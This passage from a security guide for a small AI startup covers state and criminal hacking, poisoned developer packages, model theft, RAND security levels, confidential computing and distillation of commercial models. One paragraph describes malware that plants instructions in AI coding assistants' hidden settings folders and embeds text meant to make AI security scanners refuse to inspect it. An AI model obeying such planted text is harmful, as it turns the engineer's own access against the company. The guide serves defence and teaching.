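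Google has high confidence that a single group was responsible. Its published evidence linking the group to the Chinese state is weaker and is mainly that the targets match China's interests. Google hasn't published how many emails the group took. Whitsell told CyberScoop that the known victims were probably only a fraction of the total and that the group was still active.

None of the victims Google describes is a startup, but a startup may share several of their weaknesses. The example company might run a laboratory database that staff can open from home and that nobody has updated since a scientist set it up two years ago. Some staff will use the same password for the database and email. The founder who set up the email system probably still administers it from the account they use for everyday mail. Nobody has ever checked the mail rules. But the company has far fewer systems to check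 than a university, so one engineer could find all of these problems in a day.

Hackers in such a campaign could also steal a startup's emails without entering the startup's systems. The rule covered mail that the university received, so if a company had emailed laboratory results to a colleague there, the hackers could have read them.

### Poisoned tools for AI developers

Engineers build most software from parts that other people wrote. The example company's engineers might choose 30 open-source packages, which automatically install several hundred more. The packages come from public registries such as PyPI, for the programming language Python, and npm, for JavaScript. In a supply chain attack, a hacker reaches many companies at once by adding malicious code to a product they all install, such as a popular package.

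UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, did this repeatedly in 2026. It is a criminal group, and Google does not link it to any state. In late March it claimed responsibility for compromising several developer tools, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). One was Trivy, which companies use to look for security flaws in their own software. Another was LiteLLM, which connects a program to AI models from many providers and therefore often holds the keys to a company's accounts with them. The group's malware searched victims' build systems, which turn source code into finished software, for cloud keys and tokens. Tokens let a program log in without a password. The group made money from what it found by working with ransomware and extortion gangs.

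Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors*, which summarises a Google report of 8 September 2026, describes how the group also used tokens stolen from build systems to publish malicious versions of more packages. These versions passed automated trust checks, so an engineer who confirmed that a package came from its usual publisher would still have installed the malware.

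The group's newer malware also targets AI coding assistants. It puts files in the hidden project folders where these assistants keep their settings and instructions, and where engineers rarely look. Many assistants can open files and run commands with the engineer's own access, so a planted instruction could do as much harm as a stolen password. Some samples also contained text probably meant to make AI security scanners refuse to examine them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Google suspects that developers who work faster with AI assistants also check outside packages less carefully.

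States can copy these methods. The malware is now openly available, and Google expects other attackers to imitate it. A state could also buy credentials the group has stolen, and the victim would probably assume the theft was ordinary crime.

States have attacked suppliers before. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers received the update, but the spies broke into far fewer of them. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes spies keeping long-term access to American organisations, including companies that provide software over the internet. A startup may store its code, contracts and customer records with a dozen such companies.

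### Stolen models held to ransom

Criminals have also begun to steal AI companies' most valuable files directly. Google's September report describes several extortion cases from the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers stole proprietary models, prompts, source code and research, then threatened to publish them unless the victim paid. The victims were technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe. From one healthcare organisation, attackers stole both drug research and a proprietary model, which are similar to what the example company owns.

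Press accounts of the report don't give the number of cases or specify whether any victim was a startup, so they can't show how common this is. They do show that a company can lose a model to people who have no use for it themselves. If the criminals publish the files, a foreign competitor can download them for free. Even a company that pays has to trust that the criminals deleted their copies and hadn't already sold one.

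Extortion cases are also much easier to count than espionage, because the thief tells the victim.

### How AI has sped up attacks

Google's September report also describes criminals who had already broken into one organisation's cloud systems and then used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, who says criminals will favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". The six hours don't include the original break-in, which may have taken much longer. But a startup that receives an alert at six on a Friday evening and reads it at nine on Monday gives attackers 63 hours, enough for ten such campaigns.

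The evidence about states is less dramatic. In May, Google reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used AI agents to find and verify weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm. The September report describes another China-linked group that tried to build an automated break-in system with Gemini, Google's own AI model, but did not succeed. At that point, Google had seen no real attack that ran from start to finish without people. The 16 November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", describes attackers as increasingly using teams of AI agents that work on their own.

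*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that criminals and states both increasingly use AI to automate attacks and run more of them. This is especially bad for small companies, which used to be partly protected because skilled hackers had more valuable targets. Suppose an attack takes an expert 40 hours at $100 an hour and succeeds one time in 20. It is worth trying only if the stolen material would bring in more than $80,000. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $4,000 to $100 at the same success rate, that threshold falls to $2,000.

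### Which defences to buy first

The example company can afford all of the following measures, though it may have to spread them over more than one month. They are in rough order of value for money, based on their cost and which of the attacks above they would have hindered.

1. Multi-factor login. Staff need a second proof of identity as well as a password. The best kind is a passkey or a small hardware key, because a fake login page can't capture and reuse it as it can a texted code. Two keys each for 15 people cost about £1,200 at £40 a key. This would probably have stopped UNC6508 from using the administrator's password. It doesn't protect against every attack. In May, Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop a way around two-factor login in one popular administration tool, though they still needed a valid password.
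2. Updates. Turn on automatic updates for laptops, phones, browsers and office equipment, and delete old versions of any software that staff can reach over the internet. This costs almost nothing except an occasional interruption.
3. Few administrators. Two people are enough for a company of 15, so that one can be ill. Each should have a separate account for administration and use an ordinary one for email and browsing. A hacker who tricks the founder with a fake invoice then can't change the company's mail rules.
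4. Separate accounts for building and releasing software. The build system runs code from hundreds of outside packages, so it shouldn't hold the keys to customer releases or to the laboratory data. Where it needs a key, the key should expire within an hour or so. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a supply chain attack that went from a developer's machine to full control of a company's cloud in under 72 hours.
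5. Pinned and reviewed dependencies. To pin a package is to record its exact version and digital fingerprint, so that the build system refuses anything else. An engineer then looks at each change before accepting it, including changes to the folders that coding assistants read.
6. Secrets kept out of code. Engineers often paste a key into a program to test it and forget to remove it. In April 2026 an attacker found a GitHub token that somebody had exposed and used it to rent powerful graphics chips at the victim's expense. Free scanners can find most such keys. The company must also cancel any key it finds, because old versions of the code still contain it.
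7. Logs that someone reads. A small company can't watch everything, but it can send both administrators an alert whenever anyone creates an administrator account, a mail-forwarding rule or a new access key. The Hacker News (2026) advises checking when mail rules changed as well as what they contain now, since an intruder may have deleted a rule after using it. Many services delete logs after a few months, too soon to investigate a break-in like UNC6508's, so the company should keep its own copies for at least two years.
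8. Tested backups. These come last because they do nothing against a spy, who leaves the original files in place. They matter a great deal against ransomware. Attackers now target recovery systems too, as Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* warns, so the everyday administrator accounts shouldn't be able to delete every copy. The company should encrypt the backups, since a stolen backup is as useful as the original, and try restoring one every few months.

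A company that installs every new package version on the day it appears will sometimes install a poisoned one, but if it never updates, it will keep flaws that hackers already know about. A reasonable compromise between updating quickly and pinning packages is to install security fixes at once and wait a week before accepting other new versions. People often discover poisoned packages within hours or days, so waiting gives others time to find the problem first. The company still has to read the announcement for each urgent fix, because a hacker who controls a package can label a malicious version as a security fix.

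### What Cyber Essentials requires

Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme that the UK cyber centre supports, and it gives a founder a ready-made minimum. It has five groups of controls:

| Control | What the example company would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Firewalls | Block unrequested connections from the internet and change default passwords on routers |
| Secure configuration | Remove accounts and programs that nobody needs, and lock devices when they are not in use |
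| Security updates | Use only software that its maker still supports, and install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days |
| User access control | Approve each account, close leavers' accounts, keep administrator accounts separate, and use multi-factor login for cloud services |
| Malware protection | Run anti-malware software, or allow only approved programs |

To get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a company answers a questionnaire, which a director or equivalent signs and an outside assessor marks. The certificate costs a small company a few hundred pounds and lasts a year. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements but costs more because an assessor tests the company's devices and accounts. The scheme generally covers personal laptops and phones that staff use for company data, which many startups would otherwise forget.

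Certification covers the first three measures in the list above fairly well. It would have required the university to use multi-factor login on its cloud email and to remove versions of REDCap that no longer received fixes. It doesn't require anyone to review software packages or read logs, and backups are only recommended. A certified AI company could still install a poisoned package and miss the theft for a year. The 14-day limit for installing fixes is also long when attackers can build and run a campaign in an afternoon, so the example company should treat it as a maximum.

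### What a determined state can still do

A determined state can get past all of this. It can use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. It can compromise a supplier, as Russia did with SolarWinds, and then the customers who update fastest are the first to install the malicious code. It can read the company's emails on the systems of a less careful partner. If none of these works, it can try to recruit one of the two administrators.

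Basic controls still make the state work harder. UNC6508 needed only one reused password to go from a survey server to the whole university's email. If the server and the email system had used different credentials, the group would have had to find another way in, and somebody might have noticed the attempt. The controls also limit what a spy can reach after breaking in. A spy who takes over the accountant's laptop at the example company should find invoices but no protein sequences.

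A startup with good reason to think a state is interested in it should assume that somebody will eventually get into its office network. It should keep laboratory results and model weights on separate systems that ordinary office accounts can't access, even if this slows the scientists' work a little.

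## How AI models are stolen or copied, and how to protect them

An AI company can lose its model in three ways, and each calls for a different defence. Someone can copy the weights, a single file that the company can secure. Someone can learn the know-how behind the model, which is harder to contain because it exists in code, chat messages and people's memories. Or a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers, which the company can't keep secret because it sells them.

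### How fast the weights can leave

The example company's 14 gigabytes of weights are 112 billion bits, which a data centre connection sending 1 gigabit a second can move in about two minutes. If the company limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, the transfer takes about three hours. A thief can shorten that by first compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4, a routine step that usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

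| Model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters, 16 bits | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds | 47 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |

Limits on outgoing data therefore protect large models much better than small ones. A security team has a fair chance of noticing a transfer that takes 18 days, or even four, but a thief could copy the example company's compressed model within an hour.

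The company can do better by basing the limit on what the machine that holds the weights needs to send. A protein of 300 amino acids takes about 300 bytes to store, so 10,000 designs a day come to 3 megabytes. If the machine can send only 10 megabytes a day, even the compressed file would take 350 days to send. A chatbot company can't set its limit that low, because a million answers a day at 2,000 bytes each come to 2 gigabytes. A compressed model of the same size would fit into two days of that traffic.

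These limits work only if the weights stay on that machine. An engineer can carry a copy home on a laptop or a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive. Training also leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, and one from the last day of training may be nearly as good as the final file. The example company should keep a list of every copy, delete the checkpoints it no longer needs, and store the rest where the same limits apply.

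### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, sets out the usual scale of five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

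| Level | Attackers it should stop | Most they would put into one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
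| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The levels rest largely on experts' estimates of what each attacker can do. A Level 4 system "can likely thwart" most of the attacks in its class, but for Level 5, the highest, RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this.

Most later work on the scale concerns the largest AI developers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn Level 5 into detailed requirements for data centres. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that market forces alone won't get companies to Level 5, even though they have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the five levels, which originally covered model weights, to know-how.

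A startup can reach Level 2 on its own. The cyber measures in the previous section cover much of what Level 2 requires, but it also requires keeping every copy of the weights on a server. Larger companies don't always manage that. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers at AI labs sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

A startup could reach Level 3 for one or two critical assets, but probably not for the whole company. The example company could ban personal devices and removable drives for work on the weights, keep the weights on a separate part of the network, and require two people to approve any copy. Applying the same rules to everything would leave its 15 people little time for protein research.

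A cloud provider can supply other parts of Level 3 and some of Level 4, including guards, locked server rooms, secure disposal of old drives and a team that monitors the network all night. But the startup still controls its own accounts, and guards won't protect the weights if an administrator makes the storage folder public or sells the password. Weights stored in a Level 4 building have only Level 2 protection if their passwords are managed at Level 2. Full Level 4 also includes networks with no outside connection and independent checks on where the hardware came from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some Level 4 and 5 measures to need government help.

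This leaves a startup exposed to a determined state, since RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 Level 4 operations a year. But the startup may not need to stop every attack a state could mount. If the stolen model would save a foreign rival $2 million, an attack costing a few hundred thousand dollars would be very profitable, and at Level 2 it could succeed. At Level 3, the attacker would probably have to spend more than $1 million for an uncertain result, and might do better to hire one of the startup's engineers. A state with military reasons may not weigh the cost against the savings, but most states want to steal more than 100 things, so they would still have to choose among targets.

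### Running a model on encrypted hardware

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network. To run a model, a computer has to decrypt the weights into its memory, where a dishonest administrator at the cloud provider, or a hacker who has taken over the machine, could read them. Confidential computing closes most of this gap with processors that keep their working memory encrypted. For the example company it would work like this:

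1. The company encrypts the weights, uploads them, and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The rented machine starts up. Its processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret built into the chip.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the company approved.
4. If the two match, the key service releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory that its other programs can't read.

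Anyone who copied the disk or the memory would then get only scrambled data. Microsoft and Google already rent out such machines with Nvidia's AI chips, and 14 gigabytes fits easily on one chip. At an illustrative $4 an hour, a machine would cost about $35,000 a year running all the time, or about $8,000 running only in office hours.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field should work on. The group ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth. Neither was among the six priorities it considered most cost-effective. The module is still a proposal, so a startup can't rely on it.

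Confidential computing has weaknesses that matter to a small company. An engineer who can approve new software can approve a version that sends the weights out, so two people should have to approve each change. The chips also have flaws. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a state that controls the data centre might have.

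The technology is therefore most useful when a startup has to run its model on someone else's machines, such as in the cloud account of a customer who won't send data outside. If the main danger is one of its own engineers, the startup should first spend the money on reducing the number of copies of the weights and tightening approval.

### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. In September 2026, Google reported that extortionists had stolen proprietary models from several organisations that spring.

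The two findings are compatible, since the thefts Google describes came after the review's cut-off date. Google also didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't confirm what the thieves took. A "proprietary model" could be the weights of a large language model, a small program that predicts hospital admissions, or the code that defines a model without its trained weights. It is reasonable to believe that criminals now steal companies' models, but there is still no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading model.

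Weights had also leaked before 2026 without a break-in. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI startup Mistral, then less than a year old, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. Because weights held by a customer can leak too, the example company should let customers query its model without giving them the weights wherever it can.

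Companies that host AI models for others are an obvious target. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks, a Californian firm with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, a criminal group took billing information and secrets that give access to other systems. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud provider that Fireworks used for its own research machines, and through it reached datasets and "other AI-related data". Fireworks hasn't said that anyone took model weights. Most of the customers who trusted Fireworks had probably never heard of this provider. Before uploading a model to a specialist host, a startup should ask which other companies' machines the model will run on.

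### Protecting the training data

Limits on outgoing data don't protect the example company's laboratory results, because the files are so small. If each of 400 results takes up a kilobyte, a thief can send them all out in a third of a second at 10 megabits a second. The results may also be worth more than the weights. A rival can use them to train its own model and later a better one. They also show which proteins failed in the laboratory, which a rival can't work out from the weights alone.

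The company can keep the results in a database that lets scientists look up individual proteins but not export the whole set. The training program can read the data on the server, so no engineer needs a copy. When a partner needs one, the company can add a few invented proteins, different for each partner, and record who received which. If those proteins turn up in a competitor's database, the company will know whose copy leaked. It must tell partners that their copies contain invented proteins, so that nobody spends money testing them, and it must keep those proteins out of its own training runs.

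A model can also reveal its training data, because it may memorise examples and repeat them. A customer who asks for thousands of similar designs might receive a few of the company's unpublished sequences. A simple program can compare each design with the laboratory database and hold back exact or near matches.

### Why know-how leaks so easily

Linwei Ding took know-how from Google rather than a model. He copied thousands of pages of documents describing how its AI data centres worked. Other valuable know-how fits on one page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the idea behind the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to guard.

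The conclusions draw on 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much at a conference without meaning harm. They also judged that even an amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems. The group was small, but these routes match the thefts that courts and companies have documented.

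Stolen weights work straight away, but a thief needs computers, data and capable engineers to use a stolen idea. The idea can then improve every later model the thief builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on human preferences, which made chatbots far more useful. Anyone who had learned the method before its publication could have applied it to each new model.

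Ideas also lose their value as others catch up. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. On that trend, a secret that halves a company's computing bill puts it roughly eight months ahead of the field, so guarding it for five years makes little sense. A list of failed laboratory experiments keeps its value longer, because without it rivals would have to pay to run the same experiments.

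#### How far splitting up knowledge helps

The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. They illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how a training recipe depends on the data her team collects. With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At Level 2, her manager asks the team working on the recipe, which sends her a summary. At Level 3, each project has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and software logs the summary when it passes between teams. At Level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people carry the summary between sealed buildings on a storage device.

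The example company should stop at the summary. Suppose its three experts each have a 10% chance of leaving in any year. If each knows only a third of the recipe, the company has a 27% chance of losing at least one part. If all three know everything, the company loses the recipe only if they all leave, which has a 0.1% chance of happening. Splitting the recipe would force a spy to recruit three people to get all of it, but ordinary resignations are a much bigger danger to a company this size. Writing everything down would solve the resignation problem but create a document that a spy could steal.

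The three experts would also work more slowly if they couldn't talk freely with each other, because the cause of a bad result may be in the data, the training code or the laboratory. The other 12 staff rarely need the full recipe. If each of them asks for two summaries a week and each summary takes 15 minutes to write, the experts lose six hours a week in total. The company can reduce this time by keeping a page of standard answers.

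Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts argued most over measures that slow people down. Both sides mostly accepted that stronger security was needed and that it would slow work, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the delay. For a startup whose main advantage is speed, measures beyond Level 2 usually won't be worth the delay, with a few exceptions for things like the laboratory records.

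A chatbot can undo even this modest separation if a startup connects it to all its files so that staff can search them, because anyone can then ask it for the training recipe. The chatbot should only use files that the person asking is allowed to open. People who leave take much of their know-how with them, so the best protection is often to give the three experts good reasons to stay, such as shares they earn over several years.

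### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a rival sends the model many prompts, stores the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to answer the same way. This requires no access to the original model's weights or the firm's staff. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize the sum of −log p(y | x) over all the stored pairs, where p(y | x) is the probability that the student answers prompt x with the stored answer y. An answer the student would give 90% of the time adds 0.1 to the sum, while one it would give once in a thousand times adds 6.9, so the student changes most where it differs from the original.

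AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese companies distilling Claude, Anthropic's model, without permission. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed response. It also had Claude grade other answers so that its own model could learn from the grades.

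Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

In total, about 24,000 accounts produced 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a single month that would be 22 a day, which a busy programmer might easily send. Limits on each account would therefore catch little. Moonshot, however, used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges. A limit would have hindered it more, at least until it opened new accounts.

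Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Technical details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

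These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, campaigns for limits on chip sales to China, and published its conclusions without the records behind them. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the claims. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month, telling members of Congress that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models.

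#### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US government made its most detailed accusation so far, in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also described resellers known as "transfer stations", and teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions that their companies had bought in bulk.

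The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those campaigns show that the companies found distillation useful, but not how much of their progress came from it. DeepSeek reported fine-tuning its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have made a real difference to such a model, though they would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in its earlier training. After an earlier White House memo, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article that supports sanctions on the companies, acknowledged that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any of them.

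Some details in the agencies' account can't be right as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong dates. The main accusation could still be true, and it fits what Anthropic and OpenAI had reported, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the details.

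Models built through distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote in April, according to Asia Times. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued these models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation. A company that depends on another's answers has to keep collecting them. But a startup can still lose customers to a copy if those customers are happy with a slightly worse product at a fifth of the price.

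### Espionage, theft or breach of contract?

Newspapers have called these campaigns espionage, including the Washington Examiner in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Using fraudulent accounts is deceptive, but state espionage also requires a link to a government, and the evidence for that is weaker. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated the companies, and that they only infer Beijing knew about the campaigns. A government can know about and welcome what its companies do without having asked for it. On the public evidence, these are commercial campaigns from which the Chinese state may benefit.

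It is harder to say whether training a model on another model's answers is legally theft. A company can't easily claim that answers it sells to the public are secret, and American trade secret law allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. But the same law forbids obtaining a secret through misrepresentation, which may include using a false name on an account. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model's owner could argue the same about millions of answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the new model learns to imitate the original without obtaining its weights or code.

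Breach of contract is the easiest claim to make. Anthropic's terms forbid both the false accounts and access from China. But an American startup would struggle to collect damages from a Chinese company that signed up through a reseller under a false name.

China rejects all three descriptions. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-owned Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

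The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and the American agencies agree. They object to the false accounts and the evasion of regional limits, which the ministry's reported comments don't address. The ministry also alleges a double standard, because American companies have distilled Chinese models. That comparison is weak where the Chinese developer permits distillation, as DeepSeek does in R1's licence. Western critics make a stronger version of the charge, because American AI companies trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. An author may see little difference between that and what happened to Claude, but a wrong done to authors doesn't entitle another company to open accounts under false names.

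What governments do will depend partly on which description prevails. In April 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would have officials list the companies responsible and allow the president to impose sanctions on them, according to Just Security. The bill is about the most advanced American models, so a startup is unlikely to benefit soon. AI companies also hesitate to warn one another about suspicious accounts, because they are unsure what competition law lets them share.

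### What a startup that sells access can do

A startup has one advantage over Anthropic, which is that it can know its customers. The example company might have 30 of them, all laboratories and drug makers. It can refuse anonymous sign-ups, speak to each customer before opening an account, and check that the organisation exists and has a use for designed proteins. Running 20,000 false accounts is impossible at a company that opens two a month. A startup that sells to the public through a website loses this advantage and needs the measures below even more:

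- Set limits for each customer organisation, and group together accounts that share a payment card, an internet address or the same pattern of requests. Raise a new customer's limit gradually.
- Return only what the customer needs. The example company can send its ten best designs without the model's probabilities, its reasoning or the hundreds of designs it rejected.
- Look at what customers ask for. A drug maker usually wants many variations on a few targets. Someone collecting training data is more likely to ask for a few designs on each of thousands of unrelated targets.
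- Forbid customers in the contract from training a competing model on the answers or reselling access, and reserve the right to suspend the account while investigating.

A company's pricing also affects how much it costs to copy its model. If a rival needs 100,000 designs to train a useful imitation, they would cost £500,000 at £5 each, and the rival might prefer to build its own model. If the company offers unlimited designs for £1,000 a month, the rival could collect the same number for a few thousand pounds.

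The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, and SecureWorld reports that they advise against telling the account holder, who could then switch accounts. A startup shouldn't do this, because detection systems can mistake a heavy legitimate user for a distiller, as SecureWorld warns. If the example company secretly sent worse proteins to an honest drug maker, that customer might spend six months testing them in the lab, and customers who heard about it would stop trusting the company's designs. With only 30 customers, the company can instead suspend the suspicious account and call the customer.

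Some startups will come across resellers who offer access to Claude or GPT far below the official price. Whoever runs such a service can read everything that passes through it, including the source code and unpublished results that engineers paste into their prompts. A startup that uses one to save a few hundred pounds a month risks exposing its secrets, and will lose access without warning when the model's owner bans the account.

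## Research partners, publication, travel and foreign law

The founders of a university startup have usually shared their most valuable research with outsiders before they form the company. Suppose the example company's three experts built the first version of its model in a university laboratory, with two doctoral students, a visiting researcher and a partner laboratory abroad. Any of these collaborators may still have the early code, the first results or a working password.

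### Leaving the university

The founders first need to find out who owns the research. In Britain an employer normally owns the inventions its staff make as part of their job, so the university probably owns the three experts' early work and would have to license or transfer it to the company. Students aren't staff, so they often own what they invent unless they have signed it over. Sponsors and partner universities may have rights under their own contracts.

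A form signed by a visitor can change who owns an invention. A Stanford researcher who had agreed to assign future inventions to the university later visited a biotechnology company, Cetus, to learn a technique, and signed a form that gave Cetus his inventions immediately. The drug maker Roche bought that part of Cetus and sold HIV tests based on the work. Stanford sued Roche and lost, in a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2011. The example company should get signed transfers of invention rights from everyone who contributed, including students and visitors.

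The founders also need to know who can still open the files. *Trusted Research Guidance for Academics*, published by NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, describes a university that found many people using its buildings and network whom it had never recorded as staff. Researchers from overseas institutions had approached individual academics informally and paid for their own short stays. Most probably came only to do research, but a university can't close the accounts of visitors it hasn't recorded.

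The company should set up new accounts and invite people one at a time instead of continuing to use the laboratory's shared folder. It probably can't make the university delete its copy, which may be needed to support published papers. The founders should assume that everyone with access to the old folder knows its contents, and concentrate on protecting new work. For each joint project that continues, they should write down who receives the results and when the arrangement ends.

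A founder can ask a university's technology transfer office, which licenses the university's inventions to companies, whether a foreign company already has a licence for related work. American offices must track licences with foreign entities so that their universities can report them, according to COGR (2025), an association of research universities.

### From Trusted Research to Secure Innovation

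The National Protective Security Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre publish Trusted Research, the British security guidance for universities. It deals mainly with the risk that a hostile state will join a research project openly and receive the results without stealing anything. Trusted Research advises researchers to work out which of their projects are sensitive, since most aren't, and to check a partner's military and government links as well as its finances. It also advises them to keep projects separate where necessary, so that one sponsor can't see work that another is paying for.

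NPSA's *Trusted Research* doesn't tell universities to avoid foreign partners, which would be impractical. It reports that 60.4% of British research outputs in 2021 had an international co-author, and that collaborations with China grew by 34.7% between 2018 and 2021.

Researchers who start a company move from Trusted Research to Secure Innovation, which has more requirements. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, expects universities to follow the former and companies the latter. In ARIA's *Secure Innovation & Trusted Research Guidance*, the only item on the list for universities is to review and implement NPSA's guidance. A company must, among other things, make a board member responsible for security, identify its critical assets and get Cyber Essentials certification within six months. ARIA also strongly advises background checks on partners and a travel policy.

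Some universities tell founders about the change. In *The Secure Innovation Action Plan*, Cambridge Enterprise, the University of Cambridge's commercialisation arm, directs founders to the free online planning tool. The part-funded security reviews are open to organisations with fewer than 250 employees. The UK cyber centre's *Protecting the UK's thriving Research and Innovation sector* describes the reviews as particularly relevant to spin-outs, companies that universities or their researchers set up to sell their inventions.

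The overlap between a startup and its founders' university can last for months or years, because founders often keep their university posts and the company often keeps using the university's equipment. Each side may assume the other is looking after a server or a freezer of samples. A one-page agreement that names who controls each account, dataset and set of samples would prevent most of this confusion.

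### Publish, patent or keep secret

University researchers usually publish what they find. A company can also patent a finding or keep it secret.

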